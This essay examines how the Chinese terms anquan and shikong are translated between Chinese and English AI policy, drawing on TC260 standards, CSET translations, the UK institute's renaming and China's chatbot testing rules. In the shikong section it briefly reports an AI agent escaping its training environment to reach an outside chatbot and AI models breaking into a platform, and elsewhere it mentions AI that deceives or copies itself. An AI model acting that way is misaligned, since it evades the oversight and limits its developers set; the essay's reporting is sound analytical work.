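# Translating "safety", "security" and "loss of control" between Chinese and English AI policy

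## What do anquan and shikong mean?

Anquan (安全) is the ordinary Chinese word for both "safety" and "security". Shikong (失控), literally "lose control", is the word Chinese writers on AI use for "loss of control". Both words appear throughout Chinese AI policy. The Chinese and US governments now discuss AI risk with each other, and most people on the English-speaking side read the Chinese texts in translation.

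The phrase 防范人工智能安全风险 (fangfan rengong zhineng anquan fengxian) means "guard against AI anquan risks". It is an illustration, but TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the newest catalogue of AI risks from China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, has almost the same words in its statement of principles. An official who writes such a phrase could mean at least three different things.

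"Anquan risks" can include misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals or behave in ways their developers or users did not intend. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use the term this way in *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence"). They trace the danger to models nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machines whose autonomous consciousness people cannot control. This was not a fringe paper, since one co-author, Gao Wen, has led the Party's Politburo in a study session on AI, according to Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*.

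The official might instead mean misuse, where people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. TC260 also classes misuse as an anquan risk, and gives the example of an attacker who launches a complex cyberattack by typing instructions in plain language.

Anquan may also refer to the security of the political order. In *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理* ("How AI affects political security, and how to govern the risks"), Zhang and Xu worry that AI will loosen some users' attachment to mainstream ideology and weaken public identification with the political system. They make this meaning explicit by writing 政治安全 (zhengzhi anquan), "political security". Without the word "political", readers would have to rely on context.

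The phrase covers more than these three meanings. TC260 also lists supply chains among AI anquan risks, objecting that "certain countries" use export controls to cut off chips, software and tools, so in this usage an American export licence is an AI anquan matter.

### How English divides the field

English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" for accidents and unintended behaviour and "security" for threats from adversaries. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) formalise this distinction in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They define AI safety as the property of a system that avoids "causing unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as the property of a system that stays "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations" and so preserves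 its confidentiality, integrity and availability. A security problem therefore requires an asset, an adversary who wants access to it, and a weakness the adversary can exploit, while a safety problem can arise without an adversary.

They borrow an example from computer networking. Alice sends Bob a message *m*. Noise on the line may garble it, so she attaches a checksum, a short value *S* = CRC(*m*) that anyone can compute from the message. Bob repeats the computation on what he received and compares the results. This catches accidental errors but doesn't stop an attacker, Eve, who can change the message and compute a matching checksum. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Alice wants the message to arrive intact in both cases, but noise and tampering require different tools.

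The line between safety and security is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Lin and colleagues complain that the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of risks from advanced AI, treats malicious use as a safety matter, but they admit that cases of misuse are hard to classify. A terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon intends harm, but the target is a city, and the chatbot's data and algorithms may be unaffected. Protecting a ruling party doesn't clearly fit either category.

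English speakers can mark a change of policy by changing one noun. In November 2023 the British government founded an AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute to stress national security and criminal misuse. *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All Anquan Is the Same") (Zhao, 2026) opens with this case. Translated word for word into Chinese, both names are the same, because *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security".

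### Anquan: free from danger, whatever the source

The first character of anquan (安全) is 安 (an), which suggests calm or peace, and the second is 全 (quan), which means whole. Together they mean a state free from danger, whether the danger is a faulty brake or an invading army. The same word appears in the Chinese terms for seat belt (安全带, anquan dai) and the United Nations Security Council (安全理事会, anquan lishihui).

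What usually settles the meaning is the noun in front.

| Compound | Pinyin | Usual English | Typical danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 网络安全 | wangluo anquan | cybersecurity | hackers, network failures |
| 数据安全 | shuju anquan | data security | theft, leaks, tampering |
| 生产安全 | shengchan anquan | workplace safety | industrial accidents |
| 食品安全 | shipin anquan | food safety | contaminated food |
| 粮食安全 | liangshi anquan | food security | too little grain |
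| 国家安全 | guojia anquan | national security | threats to the state |

The noun before anquan, however, can name either the thing to be protected or the source of danger. "Data anquan" means protecting data, while "food anquan", when the topic is contamination, means protecting people from harmful food. 人工智能安全 (rengong zhineng anquan), "AI anquan", can mean protecting AI systems from attackers or protecting people from AI systems, so "AI" narrows the word much less than "food" does. Usage has not settled on one meaning either. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research report on AI anquan governance", 2026), from the state think tank 中国信息通信研究院 (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology), compares AI anquan with the older fields of network and data anquan and finds its risks more varied and its defences still experimental.

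Zhao, who teaches cybersecurity at Wuhan University, says that Chinese specialists know the difference between an accident and an attack perfectly well but lack an easy, fixed way of writing it down, so each author has to make it clear from context. He thinks this causes real problems, and gives the example of a company that argues its self-driving system can handle every hazard on its list. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives the road. This is a security breach, and it invalidates the company's safety argument. If the review papers use "anquan problem" for both safety and security, the reviewers may recheck the list of hazards and never ask who might attack the car.

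Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so Chinese scientists have to decide which to use when they write in English. In *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines*, Wu, Wang and Shi (2026) combine the two as "security and safety", shorten that to "SS", and treat it as one subject. But when they list its branches, they use only one of the words for each, as in "financial security" and "traffic safety".

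The two meanings also merge when English texts are translated into Chinese. British, American and allied cyber agencies published guidelines for "secure" AI, and the Chinese edition, NCSC's *安全AI系统开发指南* (2024), uses anquan in its title. Google's *安全*, a page for developers about AI safety, uses the same word as its heading and again further down for security flaws. The overlap therefore comes from the language and doesn't prove that officials are being evasive. Translators working from Chinese into English often have to choose between "safety" and "security". *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of American, European and Chinese language on AI, counts anquan 196 times in its Chinese texts, against 102 for "model". Its table translates the word as "safety", although the study is about how governments turn AI into a security issue.

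### Shikong and kekong: control by whom, and of what?

Shikong combines 失 (shi), "lose", and 控 (kong), "control". Chinese speakers use it for a car on ice, a crowd at a stadium gate, or a political situation that is getting out of hand. In English the driver loses control of the car, but in Chinese the car is normally the subject of the verb. 车辆失控 (cheliang shikong), word for word "vehicle loses control", means that the vehicle has gone out of control. "AI shikong" likewise describes the AI as out of control, without specifying whether an engineer, a company, a government or humanity as a whole should have been controlling it.

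*Shikong* also leaves the scale open. In *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* ("Loss-of-control incidents are frequent: does AI need to slow down?"), a report for the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, Hu (2026) applies the word to a single agent that was out of control for part of a day. On 20 September 2026, the agent, at the American AI company OpenAI, found a hole in its closed training environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm within 12 minutes, and staff ended the task about two and a half hours later.

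Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI goes out of control?"), a commentary on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*, uses shikong much more broadly. There the word covers both the break-in by OpenAI models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 and the prospect that AI escapes human control altogether, to which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave a chance of 10 to 20 per cent. Zheng (2026), in *防范AI"失控"，中美如何合作* ("Preventing AI 'loss of control': how China and the US can cooperate"), separates the two senses, arguing that models crossing a boundary under test conditions do not show that AI is 全面失控 (quanmian shikong), "completely out of control". The adverb quanmian specifies a complete loss of control, which shikong alone does not.

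"Loss of control" can also apply to things other than machines. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) cites a passage in TC260's previous framework, of September 2025, that applies the term to knowledge of how to make missiles and weapons of mass destruction. The fear is that terrorists will obtain this knowledge through an AI system, which may be doing exactly what its user asks. An English reader who associates "loss of control" with rogue AI will misread the passage. Expert definitions might help, but they differ between the two countries.

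The natural opposite of shikong is kekong (可控), "controllable", from 可 (ke), "can". The match is imperfect because shikong is something that happens, while kekong is a quality that a product can have before anything happens. Chinese officials call for kekong technology so regularly that the demand has become a formula, often worded as 安全可控 (anquan kekong). This is translated as "secure and controllable" in the official English text of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, the Chinese president's July speech to an AI conference in Shanghai (Xi, 2026). Sheehan notes that senior leaders had for years asked for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and that the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology, not to its technical safety.

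Both senses can appear on a single page. The 2021 article in which Liu and colleagues express fear of machines that people cannot control appeared in a journal section on AI anquan and 自主可控 (zizhu kekong). This stock phrase means roughly "independent and controllable" and refers to technology that China can build and run without relying on foreigners. TC260 uses "control" in further ways, calling a regulatory sandbox, where firms try out new products under supervision, a mechanism with "controllable risk", and asking whether people can still control and interrupt a model in operation.

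### How much weight does each kind of text carry?

The meaning of these words depends a good deal on who uses them and in what kind of document. A speech by Xi has political authority but no legal force. It doesn't bind companies, but it sets the wording for every official. In Shanghai he called for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Zhong's commentary repeated most of this list a week later, and TC260 copied the passage almost word for word into its principles in September, so neither document reflects a separate decision. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the notice of the framework's release on the state news agency's website, gave a heading from Xi's speech as the guiding principle.

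Formal decisions of the Party leadership carry at least as much authority as such speeches. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, told the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English translation. Analysts compare such texts phrase by phrase. The newsletter AI Safety in China judged a later official readout much more specific than the plenum's single clause. That readout already included the items on monitoring, warning and emergency response.

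TC260's frameworks rank lower because they are guidance, not law. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview on state television's news service, the law scholar Wen Yuheng compared Framework 3.0 to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Guidance can also lead to standards quickly. Sheehan and Singer report that within four months of publishing its first framework, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out. A detailed technical standard can have more practical force than leaders' statements. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a company must satisfy the internet regulator's standards before it can legally launch a model in China.

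Advisory norms from a single ministry rank below these, followed by commentaries and press articles, which are better evidence of how people use a word than of what the state has decided. Sheehan's history of one phrase shows why a source's rank matters. In 2021, an expert committee under the science ministry asked that AI remain "always under human control", which he treats as a hint. When Xi put the same demand into his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, it became a principle backed by the top leadership. Sheehan is more cautious about China's signature, weeks later, on the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union adopted at Britain's AI summit. Beijing had other reasons to sign, including the fear of being shut out of international rule-making.

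Diplomatic texts need their own ranking. A joint statement has the most authority because both governments have accepted the same wording, although even there the Chinese and English versions can differ. A readout is one government's own account of a meeting, so it is weak evidence of what the other side agreed to, though good evidence of what that government wants people to hear. Papers from Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts and former officials, do not commit any government. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy run one such dialogue on AI, and its participants have been able to define their terms in writing, which summit drafters rarely do.

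## How do translators choose between "safety" and "security"?

Translators of Chinese AI documents have to choose an English word for anquan (安全), and competent translators choose differently. The best-documented case is TC260's standard for generative AI services, meaning chatbots and similar tools that companies offer to the public. Its Chinese title, 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求, contains anquan once. TC260 printed its own English title on the cover of the February 2024 version, "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, used "Basic Safety Requirements" in its translation of the same text.

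CSET explains its choice in a translator's note, first attached to its English edition of TC260's October 2023 draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). CSET acknowledges that anquan can mean either "safety" or "security" and that the Chinese authors preferred "security". It still uses "safety" in most places because, it says, the authors are mainly concerned with "accidents or unforeseen problems" and much less with "deliberate abuse or sabotage". Lin and colleagues draw roughly the same distinction, except that CSET's "deliberate abuse" also includes people using a working chatbot to harm somebody else.

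CSET's reading of the 2023 draft is fair. Most of the clauses are about training data and model outputs, and a chatbot's maker would see a forbidden answer as an accident. An official who sees the same answer as a political threat might call it a security matter. The draft also told companies to refuse questions that clearly try to draw out illegal content, which defends against deliberate abuse.

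The case for "safety" weakened as the standard added more security measures. In the February 2024 version, which CSET published as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the committee added a supply chain check for chips and software and told companies to watch for malicious inputs. The final national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards administration (SAC), adds regular inspections for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that let an attacker change what a model does. CSET translated the final standard in May 2026 and reprinted its 2023 note word for word.

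TC260 kept "security" too. A commercial catalogue of Chinese standards lists the final version, *GB/T 45654-2025*, as "Basic security requirements", and the legal press had already used that word for the draft, as in Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The committee probably prefers "security" because its field is cybersecurity. The title of the national standard begins with 网络安全技术 (wangluo anquan jishu), "cybersecurity technology", so the full Chinese title contains anquan twice. CSET's English title, "Cybersecurity Technology - Basic Safety Requirements", translates it first as "security" and then as "safety".

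### How CSET's wording shifts between versions

CSET's commitment to use "safety" applies only "in most cases", and its four translations show how much the word choice can vary. Etcetera Language Group, an outside firm, translated all four, and CSET's Ben Murphy edited them. The third is the May 2024 draft of the national standard, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024).

| Version | Heading on training data | What monitoring may find | What sellers of data must vouch for |
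|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, October 2023 | Corpus Safety | "problems" | legality |
| Technical document, February 2024 | Corpus Safety | "safety issues" | source, quality and security |
| Draft national standard, May 2024 | Training Data Security | "security issues" | source, quality and safety |
| Final standard, April 2025 | Training Data Safety | "safety issues" | source, quality and safety |

The Chinese text of February 2024 uses anquan both for the issues that monitoring may find, 安全问题 (anquan wenti, "anquan problems"), and in the sellers' promises, which cover "source, quality, anquan". The subject matter does not explain why the English wording for the issues changed to "security" in May 2024 and back to "safety" in the final text, or why the wording for the promises changed in the opposite direction. An analyst comparing the English versions for signs of a policy shift would see one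 in these changes, though the policy probably did not change.

The headings of the May 2024 draft are even harder to follow. "Data Source Safety", "Data Content Security" and "Data Annotation Safety" all appear under "Training Data Security Requirements". The matching Chinese headings from three months earlier are parallel, with anquan in the same position in each.

Some of CSET's switches between "safety" and "security" follow its stated rule. In February 2024 TC260 told companies to pay attention to 安全风险 (anquan fengxian), "anquan risks", such as the use of generative AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. Those are cases of misuse, so CSET wrote "security risks". In the appendix the same Chinese term covers 31 kinds of unwanted content and poor service, and CSET wrote "safety risks". Each choice is defensible in context, but English readers can't see that TC260 used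 one term for both bioweapons and inaccurate answers.

The final standard's introduction refers providers to two companion standards, which CSET calls "Safety Specifications" for data annotation and "Security Specifications" for training data. Six months earlier, CSET had used "Safety Specifications" in the title of a draft of the second, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). A reader searching for the "Security Specifications" could easily miss that draft. The final standard also says that a provider whose model runs on the user's own device must install a "security module", whose tasks include "safety reviews" of what the model writes.

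CSET added a different note to its translation of that training-data draft. It defined safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate harm, and said that it had used either word, or both, "at the translator's discretion". CSET's translation of the annotation standard, *Cybersecurity Technology*, includes the same definitions. In the training-data draft, the translator mostly chose "safety and security", even above a list of risks that starts with data leaks, data theft and data poisoning, although theft and poisoning are security problems by CSET's definition.

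### DigiChina's translation and TC260's own English

DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, used "security" almost throughout *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019), its translation of a white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The translation warns, for example, that self-driving cars are still immature and "may lead to security incidents". Most English speakers would call a crash caused by immature software a safety incident. The translation also lists biased training data among the "data security risks" and unemployment among the "societal security risks".

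Using "security" consistently preserves the structure of the Chinese paper, which divides AI anquan into the risks that AI brings, the uses of AI for anquan, and the management of both. The uses include intrusion detection, censorship and the monitoring of public opinion, so calling them "AI safety applications" would badly mislead the reader. Even so, DigiChina writes that AI serves "cybersecurity and public security" in one paragraph and "cybersecurity and public safety" in the next.

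TC260's own English has been no more consistent. In September 2024, little more than six months after it printed "security" on the cover of its requirements for chatbots, it published Framework 1.0 in English as the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (TC260, 2024). The Chinese title, 人工智能安全治理框架, uses the same word, anquan, as the earlier document. Outsiders again replaced the committee's word, this time changing "Safety" back to "Security", as in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024), a notice from an American law firm. A European standards office in China that republished TC260's English text disclaimed liability for any "misunderstanding with regard to this text".

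In Framework 1.0, TC260 uses both "safety" and "security" for 安全 (anquan). In the opening principles, it calls for "sustainable security", equal emphasis on "development and security", and the prevention of "AI safety risks". The first two phrases come from the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, where the Chinese text has 安全观 (anquan guan), an "outlook on anquan", and 发展和安全并重, "equal weight on development and anquan". These are fixed formulas of Chinese statecraft, usually translated with "security". TC260 also tends to use "security" when writing about data, supply chains and attacks.

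TC260 soon departs from this pattern. It says that hallucinations and wrong decisions by models pose "security threats to users' personal safety". One heading warns of "traditional economic and social security risks", where an English reader may take "social security" to mean pensions. Another heading is "Safety and security risks", but the chapter that sets out those risks has only "safety risks" in its title.

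Individual Chinese scholars also switch between the two words. In *人工智能内生安全治理及发展趋势研究* ("Research on endogenous AI anquan governance and its trends"), Gui (2024) uses anquan twice in the first clause of the abstract and translates it once as "Safety" and once as "security". The following pairs show the switch. TC260 took the Chinese wording in the second row from the initiative.

| Chinese | English | Translator |
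|---|---|---|
| 人工智能**安全**治理框架 | AI **Safety** Governance Framework | TC260 |
| 发展和**安全**并重 | "equal emphasis on development and **security**" | TC260 |
| 31种**安全**风险 | "31 **safety** risks" | CSET |
| 生物武器或化学武器等**安全**风险 | "**security** risks such as" malware and biological or chemical weapons | CSET |
| 人工智能**安全**治理需要遵循内生的**安全**特性 | "Artificial intelligence **Safety** governance needs to follow the endogenous **security** characteristics" | Gui |

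### What each choice hides

A translator who keeps to one English word preserves the author's terminology but no longer shows which kind of danger is meant. DigiChina's "security" makes a software fault sound like sabotage, while "safety" throughout would make matters of state sound like engineering. Liu and Xu (2025), in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* ("China's approach to advancing global AI anquan governance, and its strategic practice"), explain AI anquan through China's Global Security Initiative, a diplomatic programme about peace and order between states. They divide their subject into common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable anquan, using the adjectives from the formula that TC260 borrowed. The Chinese text uses the one word anquan throughout this argument. If a translator writes "AI safety governance" and then "Global Security Initiative", both normal English, Liu and Xu seem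 to change the subject halfway through.

Translators who choose between "safety" and "security" afresh in each passage produce the most readable English, but readers can't see that a choice was made. They will assume that a Chinese committee separated safety risks from security risks, when in fact the translator made that distinction. They also can't search the translation for one English word to find every use of the original Chinese term.

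Translators can avoid a wrong choice by writing "safety and security", but this suggests that the author meant both every time. It also produces phrases such as CSET's "safety or security risk content". Wu and colleagues write "security and safety" to argue that the two form one discipline, a claim readers can accept or reject, whereas a translator who uses both words usually just hasn't chosen between them.

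Leaving *anquan* untranslated reminds readers that it can mean either "safety" or "security", which helps in a close study of the word. In ordinary use, it makes the word seem more ambiguous than it often is. Chinese speakers readily understand *anquan* when it refers to a seat belt, for example. Repeating the italicized word throughout an English text can also make an everyday term look like Party doctrine.

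Some writers omit 安全 (anquan) from the English. In 2025, the Cyber Security Association of China published a standard on generative AI for minors. Its Chinese title ends in 安全指引 (anquan zhiyin, "anquan guidelines"), but its English title has only "Guidelines".

Choosing between "safety" and "security" passage by passage is still the least bad method for most policy documents, provided the translator adds the Chinese in brackets where the choice could matter. CSET already does this for other difficult terms, such as "illegal and unhealthy (违法不良)" information. If it had done the same for "safety risks" and "security risks", readers would have seen that TC260 used one phrase for both.

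### From English into Chinese: the renamed institutes

Translators working into Chinese have the reverse problem, because they can't easily keep the English distinction between "safety" and "security". The British AI Safety Institute's change of name to the AI Security Institute shows what gets lost, and how unclear the distinction was in English.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name, AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. To explain the change, the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), cited the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would get a new team on criminal misuse and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. But in the same release Kyle promised that the institute's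 work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus.

Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, treated the renaming of the AI Safety Institute as a significant change in Britain's approach, but noted that the institute had already worked on weapons risks as well as loss of control. Axios (2025) discussed the plan alongside the Trump administration's retreat from safety as a goal, and quoted Vice President JD Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris that week. The OECD's entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) instead attributes the new name to "a broader mandate" that covers both safety and security. The institute still says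 on its home page that it wants AI to be "safe, secure and beneficial". Even with separate words for safety and security, English speakers disagree about whether the new name means the institute's work has narrowed, widened or stayed the same.

The change of name left little to argue about in Chinese. In October 2026 the technology news site IT之家 (2026), in *英国将加强网络防御* ("Britain will strengthen its cyber defences"), called the body 人工智能安全研究院 (rengong zhineng anquan yanjiuyuan), which, as in Zhao's example, could equally well translate the old name. Only the English in brackets after it, "AI Security Institute", shows which name the writer was translating. This is only one news report, and Chinese ministries may write the name differently. To show the change, a Chinese writer would have to explain it or add a word, as in 国家安全 (guojia anquan), "national security".

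The same report shows how translation into Chinese can add meaning as well as remove it. It describes the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as calling for more domestic AI infrastructure that is 自主可控 (zizhu kekong), the Chinese stock phrase for "independent and controllable". The phrase fits his complaint about reliance on big technology companies well enough, but it adds an association with Chinese planning documents.

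In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists CAISI beside the British and French institutes as a foreign counterpart to China's own AI safety network. CAISI's literal Chinese name, 人工智能标准与创新中心, omits anquan, which means both "safety" and "security". CAISI still tests models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but a Chinese reader who saw only the names would conclude that Washington had given up anquan and London had kept it.

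### Is the Chinese language to blame?

Chinese uses one word for both "safety" and "security", as do German, Russian and Spanish. "Seat belt" and "Security Council" are *Sicherheitsgurt* and *Sicherheitsrat* in German, *remen bezopasnosti* and *Sovet Bezopasnosti* in Russian, and *cinturón de seguridad* and *Consejo de Seguridad* in Spanish. French has a second word, *sûreté*, but it doesn't reliably separate the two meanings, because nuclear engineers use it for safety and airport authorities use it for security. English is unusual among these languages in having an everyday word for each meaning.

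German also has one word, *Sicherheit*, for both "safety" and "security", yet English readers find German AI policy less confusing, so the lack of separate words can't be the only cause of the trouble with Chinese. One reason German is easier is that much of German AI law is EU law, which has equal force in every official EU language. Anyone unsure about *Sicherheit* in the German text of the EU's AI Act can look up the same article in English. Chinese standards have no English text of equal standing. TC260's English titles come closest, but the committee doesn't use them consistently.

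Chinese writers can also be exact by using compounds. Carmakers distinguish 功能安全 (gongneng anquan), "functional safety", which is about faults, from 信息安全 (xinxi anquan), "information security", which is about attacks. Writers on AI have begun to make their own compounds. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* ("Risk analysis and response strategies of large language models for security governance"), divide the risks of language models into 内生安全 (neisheng anquan), "built-in anquan", for risks that start in the complexity of the model itself, and 应用安全 (yingyong anquan), "application anquan", for risks that arise when the model interacts with the outside world. This division does not match the English one, because attacks and accidents can each begin in either place. Translating "built-in anquan" as "safety" and "application anquan" as "security" would therefore misrepresent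 their argument.

Writers can also name the danger directly, so that less depends on how anquan is translated. TC260 did this in a sentence it published in February 2024. It first asked companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or alter itself, and called these dangers 长期风险 (changqi fengxian), "long-term risks". It reserved "anquan risks" for people who would use AI to write malware or build weapons. An English translation therefore still distinguishes misaligned systems from malicious users, whether it renders anquan as "safety" or "security".

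## When does AI anquan mean political control?

AI anquan most clearly means political control in the rules Chinese companies follow when testing their chatbots. But in the same rules, the word also covers bias, privacy and bad medical advice, and in July 2024 the Party leadership put AI anquan in a list of hazards alongside workplace accidents and unsafe food. Chinese security doctrine is broad enough to cover all of these.

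### Holistic national security

The doctrine, 总体国家安全观 (zongti guojia anquan guan), officially translated as "a holistic approach to national security", extends 国家安全 (guojia anquan) well beyond military and intelligence matters. Decoding China's *Security*, an entry in a dictionary of Chinese political terms, lists political, homeland, military, economic, cultural and information security, along with social stability. Food security also counts as national security, because Chinese officials understand it as growing enough food at home and tie it to the regime's survival.

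国家 (guojia) means both "country" and "state", so translators can render 国家安全 as "national security" or "state security". By convention, English uses "National Security Law" but "Ministry of State Security", although both Chinese names contain 国家安全. To an English reader, "national security" suggests defence against foreign enemies, while "state security" suggests secret police. *Decoding China* treats the two terms as interchangeable and argues that both ultimately mean security for the Party.

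The 2015 National Security Law supports much of that argument. Article 2 defines national security as the relative absence of threats to a list of things, starting with the state's "power to govern". Article 3 makes the people's security the aim of national security work and political security its 根本 (genben), or root. Political security means the protection of Party rule and the political system. But Article 2 also covers the people's welfare and economic development, which an epidemic or a long power cut could damage without anybody challenging the Party.

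### What companies have to test

China's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require an anquan assessment of any service with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation", as quoted in a policy brief by Jia Kai, a governance scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The duty therefore depends on a service's influence over the public, not on how capable or dangerous its model is.

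TC260's February 2024 standard describes how companies should carry out the assessment. Jia stresses that the document is not binding in itself and that its effect depends on how regulators and companies use it. The standard lists 31 "main anquan risks" (主要安全风险, zhuyao anquan fengxian) in five categories. The last two columns of the table give the minimum numbers that TC260 recommends for each risk.

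| Category, in TC260's order | Risks | Examples | Filter keywords | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | inciting subversion of state power, harming the image of the state, promoting terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | none | 20 |
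| Violating other people's rights | 7 | harm to physical or mental health, defamation, privacy | none | 20 |
| Falling short in sensitive services | 2 | inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or automatic control | none | 20 |

Criticism of the Party falls in the first category of anquan risks, racial bias in the second, and privacy violations and physical harm in the fourth.

Companies must have staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and 96 per cent must contain none of the 31 risks. They then use software to help check a sample of at least a tenth of all the data, and 98 per cent of that sample must pass. After training, the company puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and 90 per cent of the answers must be free of the risks. It must reach that figure separately with human review, keyword matching and a classifier, a program trained to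 sort text.

In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and at most 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. The second sample comes from a bank of questions on subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot can't pass by refusing every question about China.

The pass rates pool every kind of risk, so an answer that leaks somebody's home address and one that calls for the overthrow of the socialist system each count as one failure. TC260's political emphasis shows instead in the order of the list, the keyword numbers, and the bank of questions to refuse, which has to cover only the first two categories.

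There is no pass rate for the dangers that worry misalignment specialists. TC260's document has only one sentence of general advice warning about AI that deceives people or copies itself. Ng (2024), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, pointed out in the talk *AI Policy in China* that the warning came with no concrete tests. When officials began turning the document into a national standard, their first draft left out these long-term risks.

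Some items in the first category, such as terrorist propaganda, overlap with what Western companies try to keep out of their products, but they may be interpreted more broadly. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, found a set of sample questions in which academic research or public art can count as "terrorism and extremism", advocating human rights can be a threat to state power, and bad publicity abroad can be a national security risk. The samples are a commercial supplement and not part of the standard, but they deserve some weight because one of the standard's main drafting bodies helped write them.

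Regulators issued the final version of a separate standard for training data in April 2025. The public draft from a year earlier, SAMR and SAC's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), repeats the first four categories, with 29 risks and the same rates of 96 and 98 per cent. It also includes instructions for companies to protect their data with access controls, encryption and backups. Anquan for training data thus covers both encrypting a database and deleting calls to overthrow the socialist system, though a company could do one well and neglect the other.

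### The Third Plenum clause

The plenum's clause of July 2024 is harder to interpret. The Chinese is 建立人工智能安全监管制度 (jianli rengong zhineng anquan jianguan zhidu), roughly "establish an AI anquan supervision system", and the official translation renders anquan as "safety". In the plenum's resolution, the clause comes at the end of item 51, which covers public security and contains anquan seven times. That item is in a chapter on national security that opens by invoking the holistic doctrine.

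| Chinese | Official English |
|---|---|
| 公共**安全** | public **security** |
| 大**安全** | overall **safety** |
| **安全**生产 | workplace **safety** |
| 食品药品**安全** | food and drug **safety** |
| 生物**安全** | bio**safety** and bio**security** |
| 网络**安全** | cyber**security** |
| 人工智能**安全** | the **safety** of artificial intelligence |

Two economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences instead chose "security" for the English title of their article on the clause, *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (Zhang and Li, 2025). One reason they give for the new system is that it will remove institutional constraints and release new economic growth, which neither "safety" nor "security" would suggest.

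Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, takes the clause to be about large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural or industrial disasters, because it lists AI after disaster relief, food, drugs and biological hazards. He is confident that it does not refer to what chatbots write, because the resolution covers generative AI in a different section.

China Media Project (2024) combined the two passages, presenting the supervision system as part of the leadership's plan to manage generative AI better. It looked to TC260's Framework 1.0, released that September, for an idea of what the system would contain. The framework includes a concern for "ideological security" (意识形态安全, yishixingtai anquan).

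Sheehan's reading fits the layout of the resolution better, but the layout doesn't show who will carry out the clause. In August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, head of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, gave an interview about the plenum. According to AI Safety in China, he promised to maintain "safety/security bottom lines" by developing standards. TC260, which works under the CAC, had just written a standard with core socialist values at the top of its list. If the same people turned the plenum's clause into tests, they might well start from that list. Sheehan's argument also doesn't rule out political security in a broader sense, since the whole chapter is about national security and the Party treats its own rule as the foundation of national security.

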